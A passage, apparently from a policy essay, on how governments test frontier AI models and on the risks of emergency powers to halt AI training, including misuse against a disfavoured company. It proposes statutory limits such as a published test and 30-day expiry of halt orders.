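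American testing has the opposite weakness, because the testers have suitable skills but their access depends on developers' consent. A developer can leave its agreement with CAISI, and an administration can cut the centre's budget or replace its director again. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, says the order, though voluntary, builds "significant institutional architecture". The testers and their methods would be useful if Congress made reviews compulsory. If their access ended first, their skills would soon be out of date, since each generation of models can do things the last could not.

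Emergency powers could let a government act quickly enough, but it could also misuse them. The June order against Anthropic singled out a company that was already in dispute with the Pentagon. Officials could also use a power to halt training to punish a critic or help a favoured competitor. In China, where courts are subordinate to the Party, a company would have little chance of overturning such an order.

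A statute could limit misuse of the power to order a halt by specifying the test that justifies one, applying that test to every developer, and making each order expire after, say, 30 days unless a court or legislature renews it. Publishing the test would also give a rival government a standard to match.
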